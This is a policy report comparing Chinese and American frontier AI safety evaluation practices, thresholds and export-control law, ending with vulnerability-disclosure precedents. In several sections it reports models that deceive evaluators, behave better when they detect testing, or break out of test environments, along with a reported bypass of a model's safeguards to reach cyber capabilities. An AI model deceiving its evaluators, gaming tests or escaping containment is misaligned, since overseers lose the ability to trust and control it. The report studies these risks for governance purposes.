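UK AISI tests for most of the same things. On RepliBench, its self-replication benchmark, AISI found that the best models of late 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and stay there. Western categories also keep changing. In April 2026 Google DeepMind merged its risk categories for misaligned models and for models doing AI research, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

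Tests with the same name can measure different things. For its 2026 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied how well models persuade other models, which may be weak evidence of how well they persuade people. That report also omits biology and chemistry, which the 2025 report included. The laboratory may have had nothing new to report or may have thought the results too sensitive, and an outsider can't tell which.

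TC260 sorts risks by whether they arise within the AI system, in its applications, or as wider consequences for society. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares this with the EU's AI Act, which grades applications by risk, and NIST's risk framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. None of the three is a list of capabilities to test, so their categories don't correspond closely.

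TC260 has nevertheless given more attention to the dangers that worry Western testers. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. This version has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology who spoke to The Indian Express, it also mentions models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments.

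Both dangers affect evaluation itself. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this as a growing problem for American developers' frameworks. Tse and colleagues also raise the problem, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Thresholds

In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that stronger protection is needed. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that no recent leading model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line.

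Those results are too old to show what current models can do. More recently, in August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that its monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Western developers also use early warnings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that uses an "alert threshold" for signs of dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alert is meant to come before the model reaches the level of real concern, as a yellow line comes before a red one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the early American frameworks also set conditions for halting development if protections were inadequate.

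Open weights complicate this shared approach because most of the extra protections required at a yellow line work only on closed models. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating open-weight models as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than closed ones.

They estimate risk from the environment in which people use the model, the people who might misuse it, the capability it gives them, and society's ability to withstand the harm. Developers are supposed to weigh these factors together rather than test each one separately. The last factor makes it harder to agree on a common threshold, because a capability that overwhelms one country's hospitals might be tolerable in a country with better defences. China and the United States could use the same method on the same model and reasonably reach different answers. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the overall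 judgement, since it doesn't depend on a single number.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model more capable than the best closed ones, and only light checks for a model well below them. Most Chinese open-weight models have trailed the best American closed models, so this rule would usually exempt them from the strictest evaluation. Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up, which partly addresses the concern that a model could trail the leaders and still be dangerous.

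This method requires findings as well as procedures. A Chinese developer can't work out the marginal risk of its model without knowing what the best American models can do. It can look up many cyber scores, because UK AISI and the models' developers publish them, but will find less on biology. If the US government shared its methods but kept every finding secret, Chinese developers would have to guess the baseline, and might guess too high and release something dangerous.

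### Benchmarks and software

Chinese and Western evaluation documents overlap most clearly in tests of ordinary ability. Z.ai published scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from New York University, and on AIME 2026, drawn from an American mathematics contest. CAISI reproduced both scores to check its own set-up. Z.ai has also improved Terminal-Bench, a Western test, by correcting errors in it.

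Z.ai and CAISI reached different conclusions about GLM-5.2's coding ability despite using common benchmarks. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Chinese and Western documents overlap less on dangerous capabilities. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, which suggests that the company could measure hacking ability at least by August 2026. It is unclear from CAISI's report whether Z.ai skipped the tests in June or ran them and withheld the results.

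Chinese researchers also build their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the risks of advanced AI, developed at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds more complex cyberattack scenarios and examines agents that develop bad habits as they expand their own memory and tools. If these tests are sound, Western governments could learn from an exchange as well as contribute to it.

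### Elicitation and statistics

Tse and colleagues set a demanding standard for elicitation. They argue that questioning a released model reveals only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, since anyone with the weights can alter the model. Developers should therefore attack their own model before release, for instance by training it on harmful material or editing its weights, and measure the capability that a well-resourced attacker could extract. Auditors need full access to the weights to check the result.

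CAISI did less than this. It left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and said its safeguard results were a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The Chinese recommendation is stricter on this point than American government practice. But recommending a test takes less work than running one, and Tse and colleagues, who cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, give no result from an attack on the weights themselves.

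They also separate four kinds of attacker:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can cheaply retrain parts of a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

UK AISI similarly varies its elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and budgets. Tse and colleagues add that the groups can help one another. Once a professional team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, an ordinary user can download the result. A test that imitates only an unskilled attacker would miss this route.

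Both sides want repeated testing. METR found that the early American frameworks called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the architecture, the tools a model can use or how the company releases it.

The documents show the least agreement on statistics. CAISI publishes standard errors, confidence intervals and its formula for combining benchmarks. Tse and colleagues say that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models and that reports should reflect this, but they give no method for calculating the uncertainty. The omission is understandable because their document is a guide to managing risk. Given this gap, exchanging statistical methods, which are the safest part of an evaluation to share, may be useful.

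### Publication of results

Chinese organisations also publish findings about American models. Concordia's monitor covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia set it up because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, which Western researchers also complain about. By May 2026, Concordia had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stopped improving.

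DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*. Tse and colleagues call peer review good practice, and cite the R1 paper's point that stronger reasoning makes misuse more feasible if someone can still jailbreak the model. The relevant news about Moonshot has concerned restrictions rather than test scores. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, says that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, have both publicly stressed safety evaluation. Their statements show interest in the subject but are much weaker evidence than a published test of a named model.

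### Borrowing, independent arrival and coordination

Chinese testers could have borrowed methods from open Western publications, developed similar ones on their own, or worked with Western colleagues, and different explanations can be true of different documents. Secrecy could slow the spread of methods that came from publications, but it would achieve little if Chinese researchers would have developed them anyway.

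Borrowing is easiest to find in Concordia's work with Z.ai. Tse and colleagues cite a 2025 study for the method of testing a model by training it to do harm. In that study, OpenAI adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other models. Tse and colleagues also cite UK AISI on open-weight risks and NIST on monitoring deployed systems. Chinese policy writers draw on Western evidence too. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes an article that cited the *International AI Safety Report* and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of rapid progress.

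Some evidence also suggests that Chinese officials' concern arose independently. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in official Chinese thinking largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups within China that raised the issue with leaders. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* says the first TC260 framework already gave advanced AI's risks "substantial treatment" in 2024. Version 3.0 keeps that framework's three-part classification, so TC260 has added newer risks to its own scheme without adopting a Western one. This evidence is about which dangers officials worry about, not how anyone tests for them.

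Documents can also be similar because they draw on the same earlier work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a Western paper, appeared some months before the Shanghai framework and has nearly the same title. It divides the work into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The Shanghai framework has six stages that cover almost the same ground. The Western paper took its structure from other industries, and Tse and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment. Two teams that started from established risk management would probably have produced similar stages without reading each other's work.

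Coordination among researchers is well documented. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the second edition of that statement, lists Brian Tse of Concordia on its steering committee, alongside Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Yoshua Bengio. Tse also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with Stephen Casper and many other Western researchers. Casper then commented on the framework that Concordia wrote with Z.ai, as did Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Concordia held workshops on the subject in Paris and, with the Western research organisation FAR.AI, in Shanghai.

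Scientists have coordinated on thresholds as well. In July 2025, Chinese and foreign researchers signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Governments have agreed on less. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but the declaration is a statement of principles that a government could honour with almost any test.

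Several kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations. If one side borrowed from the other, there should be citations and a delay between the Western publication and the Chinese one. Copied mistakes would be stronger evidence, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same arbitrary error. One Terminal-Bench grader rejected a correct answer over a single byte, and if a Chinese test did the same, its developers almost certainly started from the Western code. Independent work should produce similar worries but different tasks, scoring rules and terms. Coordination should leave shared authors, workshop records and drafts that changed after comments from the other side.

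If CAISI stopped publishing its statistical methods but kept improving them, and Chinese methods then stagnated, that would also suggest that Chinese evaluators depend on Western publications. The test would be weak as long as UK AISI and American universities kept publishing.

On present evidence, borrowing and coordination explain most of the methods in Concordia's documents, while independent concern explains more of TC260's. Borrowing seems a weaker explanation for the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of collusion and self-modifying agents, which don't look like simple copies of what UK AISI or CAISI does. On 1 September 2026, China's cyberspace regulator warned about models escaping their test environments, after a summer in which UK AISI's own agents had acted against real organisations. Officials in both countries may therefore be reacting to the same events.

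### Where the two sides still differ

TC260's framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is unenforceable and gives outside evaluators no right to enter a laboratory. China's binding rules are older and apply mainly to services offered to the public. Poe Zhao explained that a company offering generative AI to people in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Officials can inspect its training data and algorithms. After launch, the company must continue to control content, protect users and label its AI's output.

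An open-weight release can fall outside this system, because publishing weights may not count as providing a service. Open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse, may therefore depend most on voluntary guidance. A recent revision of Chinese law created no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Not all Western rules are stricter than China's. CAISI tests unreleased models only with developers' consent. In the EU, however, Tse and colleagues write that the AI Act's code of practice requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. METR has drafted a template for these providers that includes qualified testing teams and independent external evaluators. In China, by contrast, the regulator has the clearest power to inspect companies, while outside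 testers such as Z.ai's security partners need an invitation. An American proposal to place independent evaluators inside laboratories would widen this difference, but it is not yet law.

Content control makes Chinese evaluation results harder to interpret. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry still focus mainly on practical matters such as model filing and content compliance. A model may therefore pass a Chinese safety assessment by avoiding forbidden political statements, without being tested on whether it can break into a network. CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party claims in a model's answers measures almost the reverse of compliance with those political rules. Either government would need to know which tests the other had used before relying on its judgment that a model is safe.

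Priorities also differ within China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a central government white paper that highlighted the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but didn't mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber risks. Concordia notes that Chinese officials have raised the biological and nuclear dangers elsewhere, and cautions that the white paper's emphasis may reflect China's role in international work on chemical safety.

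### What formal sharing would add

Chinese testers can already read how UK AISI sets its budgets, download Inspect and copy CAISI's formula, so formally handing over these materials would give them very little. To add anything, official talks between the two governments would have to offer something that a good researcher can't find online.

Chinese and American testers could try to agree on testing details. CAISI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was three points below the one it later published with UK AISI. If close allies can get different scores from the same public test, Chinese and American testers probably would too. They could both run an open-weight model and compare settings until their results matched. Doing so would expose almost nothing, and they could then trust the comparison a little more when one side reported on something else.

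The governments could also explain how they judge risks. The published Chinese framework relies heavily on an overall weighing of risks, and TC260's guidance doesn't show which result would lead Beijing to stop a release. American thresholds for classified cyber tests are secret. Even a worked example using an imaginary model would help each side understand what the other means by an unacceptable risk.

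The remaining gaps, in private tasks, attack scaffolds and transcripts, are harder to fill safely. A formal exchange limited to harmless methods would therefore be modest, and its main value would be to get officials to use methods their own researchers already know.

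## Export control, classification and the exclusion for fundamental research

An American tester who discusses evaluation with Chinese colleagues has to obey US export law, whatever the two governments have agreed. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. For methods and findings alike, the restrictions depend on whether the information counts as technology, whether it is or will be public, and who receives it.

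### Technology, publication and deemed exports

Under the EAR, technology means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, according to DTSA's *Technology Definitions*. It can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a conversation. A note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that information outside this definition isn't subject to the regulations.

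A bare score probably falls outside the export-control definition, because knowing how many hacking tasks a model solved isn't necessary for building or running anything. Instructions for training a model to hack are much more likely to fall within it. Export law therefore covers sensitive methods better than sensitive findings, which is nearly the reverse of what the usual proposal to share methods and withhold findings would need. A government that wants to keep a score secret has to rely on classification or on a contract with whoever ran the test.

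Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public with no limits on further sharing, for instance on a website, in a library or at an open conference. Published material is outside the regulations, except for certain encryption software and files for making guns. A confidential briefing for Chinese officials is not publication, so a tester might need a licence to hand over an unpublished document in private, but not to send the same document after posting it online.

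Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough even if no journal accepts the work. The exclusion also allows some review before publication. A sponsor may check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's trade secrets, and a federal agency may review its own scientists' papers, which lets CAISI review its own. But researchers who let a sponsor veto publication for other reasons lose the exclusion until the restriction ends.

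The exclusion covers the results of the research but not its inputs. If a company lends a university an unpublished attack scaffold to study, using it in research there doesn't bring the scaffold under the exclusion.

Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a screen can count as a release. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads a controlled answer key in California, that counts as an export to China. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains.

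Information can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without needing a licence. Most things that are not on the Commerce Control List can go to most recipients without one. But in January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR. Z.ai could still use ExploitBench and make corrections to Terminal-Bench without permission, because both were public.

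### The directive of 1985

The exclusion for fundamental research goes back to a Cold War argument about whether the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open universities. President Reagan settled the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, of 21 September 1985. The directive says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that if national security requires control of federally funded research, the government should classify it. It contrasts fundamental research with proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict.

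Laboratories still apply the directive. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California cites it and tells staff that they can use the fundamental research exclusion only if they intend to publish, no sponsor or government office has to approve publication, and nobody has restricted team membership by citizenship.

The policy works best when research is either open or classified. AI evaluation often falls in between, because testers publish the scores in a paper but withhold the tasks, prompts and transcripts. Under a note to section 734.8, results can become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The paper remains free of these controls, but the withheld material, which another scientist would need to repeat the work, may require a licence.

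### Four cases

The clearest case is a published statistics paper, such as one on error bars by a CAISI statistician and a professor in Beijing. Their formula is unlikely to count as technology, and if it did, they could rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. They can also exchange drafts before publication, because section 734.7 covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of making them public. This would change only if they accepted a restriction on publication or added material they did not intend to release.

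UK AISI's open testing tool, Inspect, is exempt from export controls because anyone can download it, so an American can send a copy to Beijing. But an unpublished scaffold that a laboratory builds on top of Inspect doesn't share that exemption, and it could be on the Commerce Control List. The list includes software specially designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software" (roughly, programs that get past a computer's protections to extract data or change how other software runs). A purpose-built attack scaffold might meet that description. Incalmo's developers avoided the problem by publishing their scaffold.

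A private set of virology questions is harder to assess. SecureBio neither publishes the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test nor intends to, and it makes no difference whether the aim is to prevent misuse or to stop models from memorising the answers. Whether the questions need a licence therefore depends on their content. The Commerce Control List covers technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, so a question about growing one of those would be more likely to need a licence for export to China than a question about a harmless laboratory strain. SecureBio might have to classify the questions one by one. If any were controlled, it would need to consider the citizenship of the virologists it recruited to take the test, even in the United States. WMDP avoided most of these problems by removing sensitive questions and publishing the rest.

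Leaving out everything on the control list might not be enough to comply with export controls. Separate rules restrict what Americans, wherever they are, may do to support the spread of chemical and biological weapons, even when no listed item is involved.

The hardest case is an unpublished exploit, or piece of attack code, that a model wrote during a test. Several answers are possible:

- If the testers intend to publish the exploit and are free to do so, they may be able to treat it as fundamental research. A tester who holds it back because it is dangerous can't.
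- If the test contract gives the developer control over the results, the tester may have no right to publish or share the exploit, whatever export law allows.
- The Commerce Control List covers technology for developing intrusion software, but not finished intrusion software as such. A transcript that explains how the model built its attack may therefore need a licence even if the attack program alone does not.
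- If the exploit were built for military use, it might belong on the State Department's Munitions List instead. That department's own exclusion for fundamental research is narrower and applies to work at American universities, so a company or a government tester couldn't rely on it.

The purpose of sharing also matters. The controls on intrusion technology don't apply to vulnerability disclosure, which means working with those responsible for fixing a flaw. An American tester could probably explain an attack to the Chinese company whose product it breaks, but might need a licence to send the same explanation to a Chinese government laboratory that only wanted to know what the model could do.

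In all four cases, the regulations are a poor guide to danger. Posting working attack code online would usually remove it from the scope of the EAR, even though posting it might be the most harmful thing the tester could do with it.

### Nuclear tests and the NNSA

For most subjects, information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The executive order on classification lists the eligible subjects, including weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

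The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear information differently. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is restricted without anyone having to classify it, so people often call it "born secret". The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control most exports of nuclear technology, and BIS does not regulate what they exclusively control.

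It is unclear how far the Act covers information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together without access to classified documents. Other publications then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided the question.

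A language model could do what Morland did and combine public sources into something the Act covers. Its answer might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen, and an uncleared tester who saved the transcript might be holding a nuclear secret. The tester would also have trouble judging whether the answer was right. A good test question could itself reveal what its designer knows about weapons.

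Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, is one way around this. NNSA experts began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. They then gave Anthropic a set of indicators, in a form that its staff could see, for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and announced in August 2025 that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The company offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

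Cleared experts turn secret knowledge into less sensitive indicators, and a company trains a filter on invented examples. Other governments could copy this approach without learning anything about weapons, because the indicators and the agency's own test results remain private. But it is a limited precedent for sharing with China. It produced a safeguard rather than a published measure of capability, and Anthropic offered it to other developers, not to a rival state. Outsiders also can't check the 96% figure without the indicators, and Beijing would have to supply its own nuclear experts.

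### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export law to access to particular AI models by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement for any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country of the Mythos and Fable models, and for access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

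A test finding prompted the directive. According to public reports, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and reach its unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing attack code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller finding. It says the technique Anthropic reviewed amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was right and Anthropic couldn't properly answer the charge.

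The letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an export carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers several parts of this new:

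- The Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
- BIS had never used the military-intelligence rule, which is tied to particular countries, to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

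An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's authority.

On 26 June, the government then sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after less than three weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert.

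The directive applied to every foreign person, and no published account mentions an exemption for evaluation, so by its terms it covered foreign testers. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and most of its staff would need a licence under such a rule. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, which wouldn't include a British institute. It is unclear whether UK AISI was running any tests when the models became unavailable.

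The directive didn't restrict evaluation methods or earlier results, so UK AISI could still have published a formula or a score. But a foreign tester without access to the model can't produce new findings, however good its methods. A control on access can therefore stop cooperation on testing even if its text doesn't mention testing.

Something similar happened in September without a known legal order, when Anthropic reportedly left the UK's safety testing institute out of pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave no public explanation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The June directive may have made Anthropic more cautious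 about foreign testers, but the timing is the only public evidence for that.

### Model weights and the November rule

A more general control on models dates from January 2025, when BIS issued the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added a category to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. The regulations still contained a provision on model weights in August 2026.

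BIS removed the category in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No list entry now specifically covers advanced model weights. Other parts of the EAR may still restrict the export of unpublished weights, and the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June. The department withdrew that directive itself, so it can still rely on the theory behind it.

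The rest of the November rule mostly concerns chips. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. An evaluation usually needs far fewer, but the limit applies to all such customers of a data centre together, and linked data centres count as one.

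WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to change the law. BIS then went further than its published advice, as it had in June.

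According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Five days before its release, the Treasury Secretary had spoken of exchanging best practices with Beijing. The two policies are compatible, because a rule about chips doesn't restrict discussion of error bars. But they show that Washington has only narrow cooperation in mind.

### Chinese export and data rules

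Chinese testers are subject to China's Export Control Law, which has been in force since December 2020 and covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Like the American rule on deemed exports, it can apply when a Chinese person or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses the border. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including personalised recommendation and interfaces that use speech. General evaluation methods do not obviously fit those entries, but a Chinese tester who built a test from a company's proprietary system would have to check whether they apply.

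China's Data Security Law of 2021 matters more for findings. It gives special protection to "important data", whose misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health, and even stricter protection to "core" state data. A transcript showing how a model broke into a simulated Chinese power grid could plausibly qualify as important data, but a score on a public mathematics test almost certainly wouldn't. Companies generally need a government security assessment before sending important data abroad.

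The regulator relaxed this in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can leave the country without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Companies may assume that their data isn't important data unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly, which gives testers a fairly clear safe harbour.

China's secrecy laws, by contrast, restrict sharing. The revised State Secrets Law of May 2024 also covers "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, a very broad phrase. If a test uncovers a software flaw, China's rules on reporting such flaws also apply. A researcher at a Chinese state institute would probably want written permission before discussing an unpublished cyber test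 with CAISI, even if the method came from a British website.

### Whether uncertainty chills harmless exchange

Critics of the American controls object more to their unpredictability than to their strictness. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive may be the start of treating AI development in general as a security matter. Users in allied countries lost access without warning. The University of Surrey has advised governments to negotiate access guarantees with one another rather than depend on commercial contracts.

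A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a scientist gains little from any one conversation with a foreign colleague. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise against conversations that are probably legal. Asking BIS helps only partly, because exporters may not rely on its advisory opinions to determine whether something is subject to the EAR. In June and November, the government also acted against advice that industry had followed for years.

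Those who put security first reply that a government can't take back knowledge once a rival has it, so it has to act before it is certain. Writing a precise rule takes months, and in that time a dangerous model may reach a foreign intelligence service. A rival can also learn from a precise rule which capabilities worry the US government. Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

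That is a good argument for being able to stop a particular export quickly, but a weaker one for withholding the general rules from developers. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS had identified the technical features that concerned it, it could list them in a temporary control category that every developer could read. Anthropic likewise accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

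There is little evidence that the uncertainty has deterred harmless exchange. Nobody appears to have measured how many conversations it prevented, and UK AISI's exclusion in September has no public explanation. The harmless layers of evaluation also have the best legal protection. Testers who worry about sharing a statistical method can publish it, and anyone may then discuss it with Beijing. The uncertainty is more likely to deter people from sharing material that is neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous, such as unpublished elicitation advice that is probably not export-controlled but that nobody wants to be the first to send.

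American law already exempts some of that material. Section 734.10 covers technology and software released in order to develop a standard, if the participants intend to publish the standard and the material is either absent from the Commerce Control List or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. American and Chinese testers drafting a public guide to elicitation budgets could exchange unpublished notes under this rule. Notes on growing a listed pathogen or developing intrusion software wouldn't qualify, because the government controls that technology for reasons other than anti-terrorism.

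## Precedents from software security and influenza research

Software security handles dangerous discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public learns about it after an agreed delay. Influenza research had no such procedure in 2011, when two laboratories made versions of a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended publishing the findings and withholding the methods, the opposite of what many people propose for AI.

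### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists five roles. A finder discovers the flaw, a reporter tells the vendor that makes the product, and deployers install the fix. A coordinator helps the others work together. The finder and the reporter are often the same person, according to CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*. CERT/CC is a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University. A typical case runs as follows:

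1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, the finder can ask a coordinator for help.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix. Until the fix is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, which is called an embargo.
3. The vendor or coordinator privately gives the fix to downstream vendors, whose own products contain the faulty code.
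4. The flaw receives a public identification number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about.
5. The vendor releases the fix, the coordinator publishes a description of the flaw, and deployers update their systems.

Open-source projects follow a similar routine, although their code is public. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to set up a list of people who get early notice and a private place to develop fixes.

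CERT/CC normally plans to publish a software flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, though it can negotiate another date with the reporter. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says the center tries to warn downstream vendors, sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. Many independent researchers allow 90 days. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide for researchers, supports enforcing the deadline because vendors could otherwise ignore a flaw indefinitely, but acknowledges that publishing an unfixed flaw hurts users.

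The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a vendor should receive reports of flaws and publish information about them, and ISO/IEC 30111 describes how it should investigate and repair them.

Coordinated disclosure can fail. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists problems such as vendors that stop responding, cases with too many vendors to manage, and attackers who start using a flaw during the embargo. The practice has lasted anyway because nobody has to decide permanently what the public may know. It limits who gets information and when, regardless of whether the information is a method or a finding.

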